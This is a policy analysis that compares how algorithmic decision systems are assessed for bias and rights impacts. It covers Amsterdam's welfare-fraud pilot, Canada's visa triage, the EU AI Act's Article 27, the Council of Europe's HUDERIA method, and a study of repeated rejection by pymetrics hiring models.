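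The accounts differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It would have had to rely on caseworkers' earlier results, which is a weaker test because the applicants may have changed.

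Investigations probably rose because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore flagged too many people, and the city could have reduced the number by raising the score needed for a flag. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may partly explain the gap, and a pilot of 1,600 applicants might be too small to show whether the model treated women and men differently. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap of about 22%, as in the pilot. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. These counts are invented, and chance would be a weaker explanation if the real ones were higher.

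Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

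### Whether an assessment can stop a project

Amsterdam collected evidence that could count against its model. It measured wrongful flags for different groups, compared them with the caseworkers' record, and measured them again in real use. IRCC also says it reviews its rules for discriminatory effects, but the main performance figures it has published are the speed of routine assessments and the agreement rate on tier 1. IRCC treats 99% agreement as a standard to maintain, so a lower rate would warn of careless approvals. The rate could not show whether people of one nationality were waiting longer than others with equally simple applications.

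Neither government has reported how its system affected applicants' lives. According to Nalbandian, IRCC does track adverse behaviour by people it has admitted to Canada, and uses the results to decide whether to change the model or its use. This can reveal mistaken approvals, but not any harm a long wait caused an applicant. Amsterdam reported wrongful flags but not missed rent payments or debts, so nobody can tell whether its prediction about the 125 people was right.

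The people affected had more opportunity to object in Amsterdam than in Canada. IRCC consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office, but most of its applicants live abroad and have no vote in Canada. They can challenge a refusal in the Federal Court, but this is little help if their complaint is about the wait. IRCC also keeps its rules secret, which it says in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* helps to prevent fraud. Das and colleagues likewise worry that people who guess at the criteria may misrepresent their circumstances. But IRCC could publish average waiting times by tier and nationality without revealing the rules.

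Benefit recipients and journalists in Amsterdam could influence the project but not control it. Recipients had seats on the Participation Council, an official body that got a variable removed from the model but could not end the project. Journalists obtained the model through a records request. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month the city had scheduled it to start, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

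A poor assessment result would not have stopped either system. Canada's questionnaire determines which safeguards a department needs, not whether it may proceed, and the peer review was advisory. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* still lists the visa system. In Amsterdam, the city put its model through every assessment on its list and still used it on real applicants.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after the pilot because the city had set conditions, measured whether the model met them, and left the decision to an official who had to defend it in public. The national scandal surely made him more cautious, and officials elsewhere might have continued a project with the same figures. Stopping was also easy because the caseworkers were still there to take over. Canada's system has handled more than a million applications, and switching it off would delay decisions for many people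 who now get quick answers. A government that wants the option of stopping should therefore test for bias while the old process still works and few people depend on the new one.

### Two readings of Amsterdam

People involved in the project disagree about what it proved. On one view, the assessment worked because the city tried an idea on a limited scale, found that it failed and dropped it before it could harm many people. De Koning had valued this approach from the beginning because the city would see whether the model worked rather than insist that it must. The tests also revealed biases among caseworkers that the city might otherwise never have measured.

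The other view is that the project should never have started. De Zwart said that the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that nobody can fairly judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and would have preferred an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the bias, because the risk of it was one reason the council had opposed the pilot.

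The council's argument from the 3% fraud rate is weaker than it looks, because Smart Check looked for significant errors of any kind, including honest ones that could leave people in debt, and these are more common than fraud. But the council was right that a fairer model would not have settled the matter. The pilot could show whether Smart Check was good enough to use, but not whether the city should score its poorest residents at all. That is a political question, and the body that raised it most directly had no power to decide it. The city could have put it to its elected council in 2019, before spending any money.

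Critics who would have stopped the project at the start also need to explain what should happen to the existing checks. When the pilot ended, caseworkers resumed their screening, which the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

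## Fundamental rights impact assessments in Europe

Amsterdam put Smart Check through a human rights assessment that EU law did not yet require. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and some banks and insurers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain AI systems. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment, social security and a fair trial. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, has published a voluntary method for similar assessments.

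### Who has to carry out an assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act contains the duty. It concerns systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III to the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the Commission's online copy of the text, two groups of deployers must assess their systems:

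- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for high-risk uses in every area except critical infrastructure;
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The welfare office would therefore have to assess its benefit-ranking model. Most private employers would not have to assess software that screens job applicants, although the Act treats it as high-risk. The insurer that charged older drivers more would also be exempt, because the duty does not cover car insurance.

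### What the assessment contains

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores applicants for personal loans. Article 27 requires six elements, which the bank might complete as follows.

| Required element | The bank's answer, in short |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model scores online applications, and loan officers decide the borderline ones |
| How long and how often | Three years, about 40,000 applications a year |
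| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants, their families, people with short credit histories |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Refusing people who would have repaid, especially members of ethnic minorities |
| Human oversight | An officer can overrule any score |
| What happens if a risk materialises | Applicants can ask for a new decision, and a named manager can suspend the model |

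The six elements do not include a list of rights, and the bank does not have to grade the risks or consult applicants. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the bank must give up the model. A bank could describe a serious risk accurately, name the person who handles complaints, and use the model anyway. Discrimination law would still apply to its decisions, but a refused applicant would have to discover the problem and sue.

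The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed, which leaves the decision to reopen it with the deployer. If the bank started using the model for mortgages, for instance, a wrong refusal could deprive someone of a home, and the old description of the risks would be out of date.

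The bank must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, on an official template. For banks this is usually the financial regulator. The bank does not need to get the regulator's approval or wait for a reply. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if the regulator has allowed urgent use of a system for reasons such as public security. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but a bank need not publish anything. Canadian departments, by comparison, publish their whole questionnaire.

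Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act. The Act itself lets companies be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for certain breaches, including breaches of deployers' general duties, but its list leaves out Article 27. A bank that skips its Article 27 assessment could therefore face very different penalties in different countries.

### What the developer has to supply

The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must test the system, check the training data for bias, and write instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks to rights and the human oversight the system needs. The deployer has to take this information into account and add what only it knows. In the example, the developer can report that the model predicts less accurately for people with short credit histories, and the bank can add how many of its customers have short histories and whether its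 loan officers ever overrule a score.

A deployer still depends on the developer to find and disclose problems, because Article 27 gives the deployer no right to inspect the model or the training data.

The deployer can also test the model's results itself, and a recent change in the law makes this easier. To check whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to it, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows deployers of high-risk systems to use this information to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the information afterwards. The regulation states explicitly that it creates no duty to look for bias, so a bank can choose not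 to run the test.

### The overlap with data protection assessments

A bank that scores applicants will usually need a data protection impact assessment as well as a fundamental rights impact assessment. Both describe the process, the people affected and the risks. Article 27 originally provided that the rights assessment would "complement" the data protection assessment where they overlapped. Since the Digital Omnibus, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

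This saves work only where the earlier document covers the right in question. In theory, a data protection assessment considers all of a person's rights, but in practice it seldom does, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the note's complaint that using data protection categories to justify a decision "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for other rights.

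The bank could show, for example, that it collected income data lawfully, stored it securely and deleted it on time, even if its model wrongly refused minority applicants twice as often as other applicants. If the bank copied these pages into its rights assessment, the document would look complete but contain nothing useful about discrimination.

Organisations can also write the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) together. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* has the organisation describe the project and the AI system once, then helps it decide which assessments it needs. The template alone is 64 pages long, so a combined assessment may still be long.

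### When the duty begins

Deployers were originally due to start carrying out fundamental rights impact assessments on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The official reason for the delay is that developers lacked technical standards to follow and many countries had not set up their regulators. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. This is a good reason to give developers more time, but a weaker one for delaying Article 27, since a bank can describe its own lending process without a technical standard. But if Article 27 had not been delayed too, the bank would have had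 to write its assessment before developers were obliged to supply the instructions that the assessment depends on.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. "More cosmetic than real" is a fair description for Article 27, because its six elements did not change.

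The rules for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus extends this exception to further copies of the same model, so a bank that bought an old, unchanged scoring model in 2029 could apparently avoid the assessment. Lenders often retrain their models on recent data, so the number of banks that ever have to do an assessment will depend partly on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems have not changed.

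The official template is still a draft. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, which the European Commission published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, wrote the draft with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the six elements, and a draft notice explains who has to answer them and when. Deployers will have to use the template once the Commission has finalised it, and an online version will follow.

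The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it plans to balance the selection by sector, size and country. These trials could provide the first evidence on how the form works, especially if the Office gave the same system to two teams and compared their answers.

### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's method is called HUDERIA, short for a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. It began with a committee that worked on AI between 2019 and 2021 and asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for a first proposal. The committee's successor adopted the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Public bodies and companies can both use it, at any point in a system's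 life. For the bank, the procedure would run like this:

1. Context-based risk analysis. The team collects information about the setting, the design and the planned use of the system, and maps what could go wrong for people's rights, for democracy and for the rule of law. The bank learns that the model relies heavily on how long an applicant has had credit in the country. The result helps the team decide how thorough the remaining steps need to be.
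2. Stakeholder engagement. The team works out who could be affected and asks them. Refused applicants and debt advisers might tell the bank that people often don't know they can ask for a new decision.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The team examines each possible harm in detail and judges how severe and how likely it is.
4. Mitigation plan. The team decides how to avoid or reduce each harm, and how to put things right for people it fails to protect. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a biased recruitment system, whose owner might adjust the algorithm or add human checks.
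5. Repeated review. The team returns to the assessment as the technology or its surroundings change. A rise in interest rates, for instance, could change both who applies for loans and who repays them.

HUDERIA goes further than Article 27 because it includes the people affected and has the team judge the severity of risks as well as describe them.

### One right in a credit-scoring system

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page names four established measures of human rights risk. Three describe severity. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it affects, and reversibility is how far those people can be restored to the position they would have been in without the harm. The fourth, probability, is how likely the harm is to happen.

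Take the right to non-discrimination. Suppose 4,000 of the bank's 40,000 yearly applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 3,000 of these would repay a loan. The model refuses 20% of those 3,000, but only 8% of the other applicants who would repay. The number of extra wrongful refusals is

$$3{,}000 \times (0.20 - 0.08) = 360 \text{ a year}.$$

The bank can't get these figures from its records, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects and wait to see who repays.

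To assess scale, the bank should consider how a refusal affects an applicant. Someone who needs €5,000 for a car may borrow it elsewhere at 20% interest instead of 8%, which costs up to €600 more a year. Another applicant may not get the car and may lose a job that depends on it. Unequal treatment is also wrong in itself, even if the applicant finds a cheaper loan the next day.

The bank could report the scope as either the 360 extra refusals or all 600 wrongful refusals within the group. Counting people can understate discrimination against small minorities. If the group had only 40 applicants and the model wrongly refused all of them, the scope would look much smaller than 360, though the discrimination would be worse. An assessor should therefore report the share of the group affected as well as the number.

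How reversible the harm is depends on how fast the bank acts. Within a week, it can correct a refusal by granting the loan. A year later, it can refund the extra interest but cannot give back the lost job.

Assessors could read probability as the risk to one applicant or as the risk that anyone in the group is harmed. A minority applicant who would repay has a 20% chance of being wrongly refused, which one assessor might call moderate. The chance that the model will wrongly refuse at least one person in the group this year is practically 100%, which another assessor might call very high. A team has to agree on which probability it is rating before it compares ratings.

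Suppose the bank then counts on-time rent payments in applicants' favor, and wrongful refusals in the group fall from 20% to 11%, which reduces the number of extra refusals to 90 a year. Scope and probability have fallen, but the scale is unchanged, because a refusal hurts each of the remaining 90 people as much as before. Keeping the measures separate makes this visible. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, enough mitigation lowers the whole system's score.

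### Its legal standing and its record

HUDERIA has no legal force. It accompanies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. States that join the treaty must meet its minimum standards for managing AI's risks and impacts, as ICTlogy notes, but they can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. eucrim's *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments* adds that HUDERIA is not meant to help interpret the treaty. A government could not prove compliance simply by showing a completed HUDERIA, and someone refused a loan could not sue the bank for failing to do one.

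The treaty also binds companies less directly than public authorities. States must apply it to their own authorities, but for private companies they can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. The bank's obligations therefore depend on what its own country enacts. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova explains the treaty's scope by how states negotiated it within the Council of Europe.

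There is little public evidence yet on how well the method works. While it was still an idea, ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that study accountability for AI, warned that the Council would need to do significant work to develop, test and implement it. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) later announced structured questions for the first step, the context-based risk analysis. Detailed resources for the later steps were still to come, so teams rating severity had general principles but fewer worked instructions.

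The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a later meeting where participants discussed how usable the questions were, who should do what, and a planned online tool. Such discussions, like ALTAI's pilot, can make a form clearer, but they do not show whether two teams using it would reach the same conclusion.

### Experience with Dutch and Catalan assessments

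The Netherlands had a tool for this purpose before the AI Act existed. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. A mixed team uses it to discuss why it wants an algorithm, what data and method the algorithm will use, and how staff will act on the output. In the final part, the team identifies the rights at stake and asks, as a court would, whether the aim is important enough, whether the algorithm serves it, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gain is worth the interference with people's rights.

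These questions make the Dutch assessment more demanding than Article 27, because they can lead a team to conclude that it should not use the system at all. The bank would have to explain how much money the model saved and why it needed the model when its loan officers could decide 40,000 applications themselves.

Amsterdam used this kind of assessment alongside five other tools on Smart Check, so the assessment's own contribution is impossible to isolate. The most specific recorded change came instead from the Participation Council's comments, which suggests that who takes part can matter as much as the assessment form they use.

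Utrecht's researchers have also guided other Dutch public bodies through the assessment. These sessions test it under favourable conditions, because an experienced guide can stop a team from skipping a difficult question, and most offices will have to work without one. To decide whether the assessment is worth the effort, those offices would need to know how many hours it took and how often a team changed or dropped its system as a result.

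Catalonia's data protection authority has gone furthest in turning such an assessment into software. It presented its method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 and released a free desktop program in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The user describes the system, selects the rights it affects and gives each right four risk ratings. The user then enters measures to reduce the risks and rates the remaining risks. The program exports a report and sends no data to the authority.

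The authority and its partners tried the method on four real cases. The Polytechnic University of Turin, whose professor Alessandro Mantelero led the design, said these cases showed that the procedure could be shorter and avoid long checklists. The authority says Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country use the method as a reference. The four cases are enough to show that people can complete the assessment, but they are weaker evidence that it works well, because the people who built the method also drew the conclusions. Adoption by governments doesn't prove that it works well either, since a government can adopt a form because it is convenient. The authority warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization".

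### Whether anyone can add up rights

Mantelero's note for researchers uses a similar method to the Catalan one, which he also worked on. Rijo reports that each right gets a level of low, medium, high or very high. The level reflects the probability of harm, its gravity, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of remedying it. The method does not average across rights or produce an overall number for the system.

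Averaging risk levels across rights can hide a serious risk to one of them. Suppose two systems are rated on five rights, from 1 (low risk) to 4 (very high risk). System A scores 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.6. System B scores 2 on every right, for an average of 2. The average makes B look worse, although only A poses a very high risk to any right. A system's respect for freedom of religion does not help a person it discriminates against. The levels also only rank risks. The step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from high to very high, so the average has no clear mathematical meaning.

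Without a total, one system is clearly at least as risky as another only if

$$r_i(A) \ge r_i(B) \quad \text{for every right } i,$$

where $r_i$ is the level for right $i$. Systems A and B fail this test in both directions, so the method does not rank them. That is no great loss for Article 27, which concerns one system at a time. It is more of a problem for a bank that must choose between a model that is fairer to minorities and one that needs less personal data. Somebody there has to decide which right matters more in this case and defend the choice.

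Assessors who don't combine ratings across rights still have to combine some harms within each right. To give non-discrimination a single level, an assessor has to decide whether ruining ten people is worse than inconveniencing ten thousand. Critics of scoring can fairly say that this only makes the problem smaller, but it also makes the problem easier to argue about, because both harms concern the same interest and a reader who can see all four ratings can object to one of them. Judges also weigh rights against each other and give reasons that a higher court can reject, and the Dutch assessment asks teams to do much the same.

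Numbers have a practical advantage. Canada's total automatically determines whether a human must make the final decision, while a list of risk levels has no comparable effect by itself. A regulator could get the same effect without a total, for instance by forbidding a launch while any right remains at very high risk, but Article 27 has no such rule.

### Deployers as judges of their own systems

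A bank that wants to use a model has a reason to rate the model's risks as low, and neither the official template nor software can remove that motive. People usually reply, correctly, that the deployer knows the setting best and that the regulator sees the result. But a regulator that receives hundreds of forms, and doesn't have to approve any of them, may read very few closely.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can access the documents they need for their work. Under the Digital Omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the deployer if necessary and respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they already have to ask the deployer directly. This gives the bank a reason to be careful, provided an equality body suspects a problem and has the staff to investigate it.

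In 2022 the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, proposed model rules that legislators can copy. The rules would require public authorities to assess algorithms that make or support administrative decisions. For high-risk systems, independent experts would audit the assessment and the public could comment. As written, the rules would not cover a private bank.

EU research funding already involves a form of outside review, in which a panel examines a project's ethics before it receives money. In the checklist in his note, Mantelero tells reviewers to ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one. The note is advice and "does not constitute official EU guidance", but an applicant who needs the grant still has to satisfy outside reviewers, unlike a deployer under Article 27.

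### Harms that no single deployer sees

Individual rights do not fully cover some effects of AI. If officials stop reviewing a system's output, as in Smuha's example, public accountability suffers even when every decision is correct. Article 27 mentions groups, so a bank has to consider minority applicants as a category, but the assessment starts from one deployer's use of one system.

Suppose five banks buy the same scoring model, and each states in its impact assessment that a wrongful refusal is easy to reverse because the applicant can go to another bank. If each bank used a different model, and each model wrongly refused one good applicant in ten at random, the chance that all five would refuse a given good applicant would be 1 in 100,000. With the same model, threshold and data, the other four banks will refuse everyone the first wrongly refuses, so the chance is 1 in 10. All five assessments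 are therefore wrong about reversibility, although each looks reasonable on its own.

The regulator is in the best position to notice this, since it will receive all five assessments on the same template. Article 27 does not require the regulator to compare them, but it could if banks have to record which model they use on the final template.

HUDERIA partly addresses harms that have no identifiable victim, because its users also consider democracy and the rule of law. A team could record weaker public accountability as an impact without first finding a person who was harmed. Measuring that impact is harder, because its scope, meaning the number of people affected, may include everyone, and there is no obvious figure for how badly they are affected.

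Averages can also hide smaller groups, as de Zwart warned in Amsterdam. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines Article 27, paying particular attention to vulnerability and intersectionality, the way disadvantages linked to characteristics such as sex, age and ethnic origin combine. It also looks beyond the 23 rights that the Act identifies. The annex to Mantelero's note gives examples from 35 articles of the Charter. A longer list makes a team less likely to overlook a right, but it also lengthens a form that many deployers will complete without help.

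## The approaches compared on one hiring system

Many real employers share a hiring tool, much as the five hypothetical banks share a scoring model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the recommendations that one software company, pymetrics, made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. An algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Here pymetrics is the developer, or vendor, and each employer is a deployer.

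### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer chose at least 50 current employees in that role, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, who made up 58.2% of applicants for the average position. Because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, recruiters were unlikely to consider anyone else.

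The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. Each applicant had an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers. They could see what the software recommended, but not whom the employers hired. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

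### Bias that disappears in the totals

Bommasani and colleagues used the US government's test for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule. It compares a group's selection rate, here the share of its members that the software recommends, with the rate of the most selected group:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{max}}}$$

A position shows adverse impact if this ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Suppose a model recommends 240 of 400 white applicants (60%) and 36 of 80 Black applicants (45%). The ratio is 0.75, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so the position shows adverse impact.

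Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

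When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Another test result was that 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, and these positions received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the most selected group's rate in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

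The 10.62% figure is conservative because the researchers corrected for the failures expected by chance among hundreds of positions. Without the correction, 136 positions fail, or 17.6%. However, about 60% of applicants did not report their race, and those who did may differ from the rest.

De Zwart's warning in Amsterdam about smaller groups applies here too. Among applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women specifically.

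These results can justify an investigation, but they do not prove that any employer broke the law. They are still troubling because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and the games included no questions about race.

### Repeated rejection of the same people

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the software recommends a person for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% of these people would have been rejected by all four ($0.418^4 \approx 0.03$). The researchers used a more careful baseline, calculated from the rejection rates of the positions each person had chosen, and found more systemic rejection than it predicted at every number of applications.

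Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and the rate among them was 4%, or about 21 people. Most applicants applied to just one position, so the data don't measure repeated rejection for them.

Some employers used the same model, but few people applied to two of them. The games are probably a more common cause. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so a person who played badly once had the same results at every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period.

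The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

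To show that this pattern is unusual, the study compares it with an experiment by Patrick Kline and two co-authors, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections matched the prediction for employers deciding independently. But Kline and his co-authors wrote the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters would also reject some repeatedly.

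Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well. Their study therefore shows that the rejections are linked, but not how many are mistakes.

### What each party could have found

The study did not test any governance framework, so applying the frameworks to pymetrics is a thought experiment based on the study's figures and each framework's requirements.

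An employer filling in ALTAI would have to say whether it had a strategy for avoiding unfair bias, and it could truthfully answer yes because pymetrics adjusted its models for this purpose. A more careful employer would ask for the ratio at each of its positions and might discover that one position failed. To get that answer, it would also have to let pymetrics collect data on applicants' race, which each employer could refuse to allow.

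Neither employer would discover systemic rejection. For an average position, the software does not recommend about 1,000 people, and the employer cannot tell which of them it has also rejected at other employers. A Canadian department would have the same problem because its questionnaire scores one system at a time. A European public employer might even write in its fundamental rights impact assessment that rejected applicants can easily apply to another employer, as each of the five banks did.

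Pymetrics could have found both problems because it had the scores, the race of many applicants, and an ID for each person. But it published only pooled results, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone required it to count repeated rejections.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which have been postponed, will cover vendors of hiring software. But a vendor could test each of its models for accuracy and bias without checking how often several of them reject the same person.

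In Mökander and colleagues' scheme, an application auditor who examined one employer's logs could find a failing position that an auditor examining the vendor's whole product might miss. New York City's rules for hiring tools let a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers, and the official example appears to merge all of it. On merged data, pymetrics has a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and passes, despite the 82 positions that fail. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

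An auditor with the vendor's complete records could also count systemic rejections, but would need a reason to do so. Auditors conducting a governance audit of pymetrics might find one by asking who in the company is responsible for effects that span multiple customers.

Repeated rejection belongs in Weidinger and colleagues' systemic impact layer, but the outsiders mainly responsible for that layer lack the data. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, collects yearly reports from large employers. These contain anonymous totals, so the agency cannot follow a person between employers. Its authority covers discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and age, but many of the people whom the software rejects everywhere may have none of these in common.

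An assessment list therefore misses systemic rejection because the person completing it has records from only one employer, and a layered framework can miss it because nobody has a duty to do the work the framework describes. The researchers could examine data across employers only because pymetrics agreed to let them. They suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such data from vendors, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act for very large platforms.

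### The frameworks side by side

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency, is a general, voluntary guide built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It mentions systemic risks and interactions between AI systems, so an employer or vendor could use it to investigate repeated rejection, but neither is required to. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that federal procurement guidance, sector regulators and state laws have given it some practical force. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House asked it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

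The other document is ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It gives guidance on running an impact assessment, including when to do it, who should approve it and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. It covers people the system affects directly and other interested parties, and includes an example template. ISO sells it for 181 Swiss francs.

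The first four rows of the table list duties that researchers have proposed. The duties listed for Illinois, Canada and Article 27 are binding or will become so.

| Framework | Unit assessed | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty | Regulator's role | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasser and Almeida's three layers | AI governance as a whole | Follow principles, write an impact statement | Hardly mentioned | Build institutions, legislate later | Impact statement | No set consequence |
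| Agarwal and Nene's five layers | The chain from law to certificate | Test against standards, seek certification | Little | Write the law | No set rule | No certificate |
| Mökander and colleagues' three audits | Company, model and product | Accept audits | Little | Receive extracts from the governance audit | Report or summary on the product | Redesign or withdraw the product |
| Weidinger and colleagues' three layers | Outputs, human use and wider effects | Test capability | No clear place | Help evaluate systemic impact | No set rule | No set consequence |
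| Illinois audits | A large developer's risk management | Publish a framework, hire an auditor every year | None | Attorney general enforces | Summary and redacted report | Fines for breaking the Act |
| ALTAI | One system | None, voluntary | None, voluntary | None | None required | Recommendations |
| Canada's questionnaire | One system | Allow inspection, by contract | Complete it before launch | Oversee; approve the riskiest systems | Full result | Stricter safeguards |
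| Article 27 assessment | One deployer's use of a system | Supply test results and instructions | Assess before first use, notify the regulator | Receive results without approving them | Summary, from public authorities only | No automatic consequence |
| HUDERIA | One system in its setting | None, voluntary | None, voluntary | Each state decides | No set rule | Mitigation plan |
| NIST framework | An organisation's management of AI risks | None, voluntary | None, voluntary | None directly | None required | The organisation decides |
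| ISO standard 42005 | One system | None, voluntary | None, voluntary | None directly | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

Canada's questionnaire is the only list in the table whose result automatically changes what the deployer must do. It is also the only one that requires every deployer it covers to publish the full result. The Illinois Act has stronger penalties, but it would not cover pymetrics because the company's models are far too small.

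None of the eleven approaches requires anyone to combine results from different deployers. European regulators could compare the Article 27 assessments they receive, but most private employers are exempt, so the regulators would learn little about hiring.

### Published comparisons of frameworks

Most published comparisons examine what frameworks contain rather than what people find when they use them. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) maps 16 frameworks collected in November 2022, nine of them from governments. The 16 include ALTAI, Canada's questionnaire, the Dutch rights assessment and a draft of NIST's framework. The paper compares which ethical principles each framework covers, who takes part, which development stages, regions and sectors it applies to, how the assessment works, and whether it suggests ways to reduce risks.

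Several of their findings matter for the hiring case:

- Only three frameworks considered the people who buy AI systems, which is the position of every pymetrics customer.
- Only five included contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge a decision.
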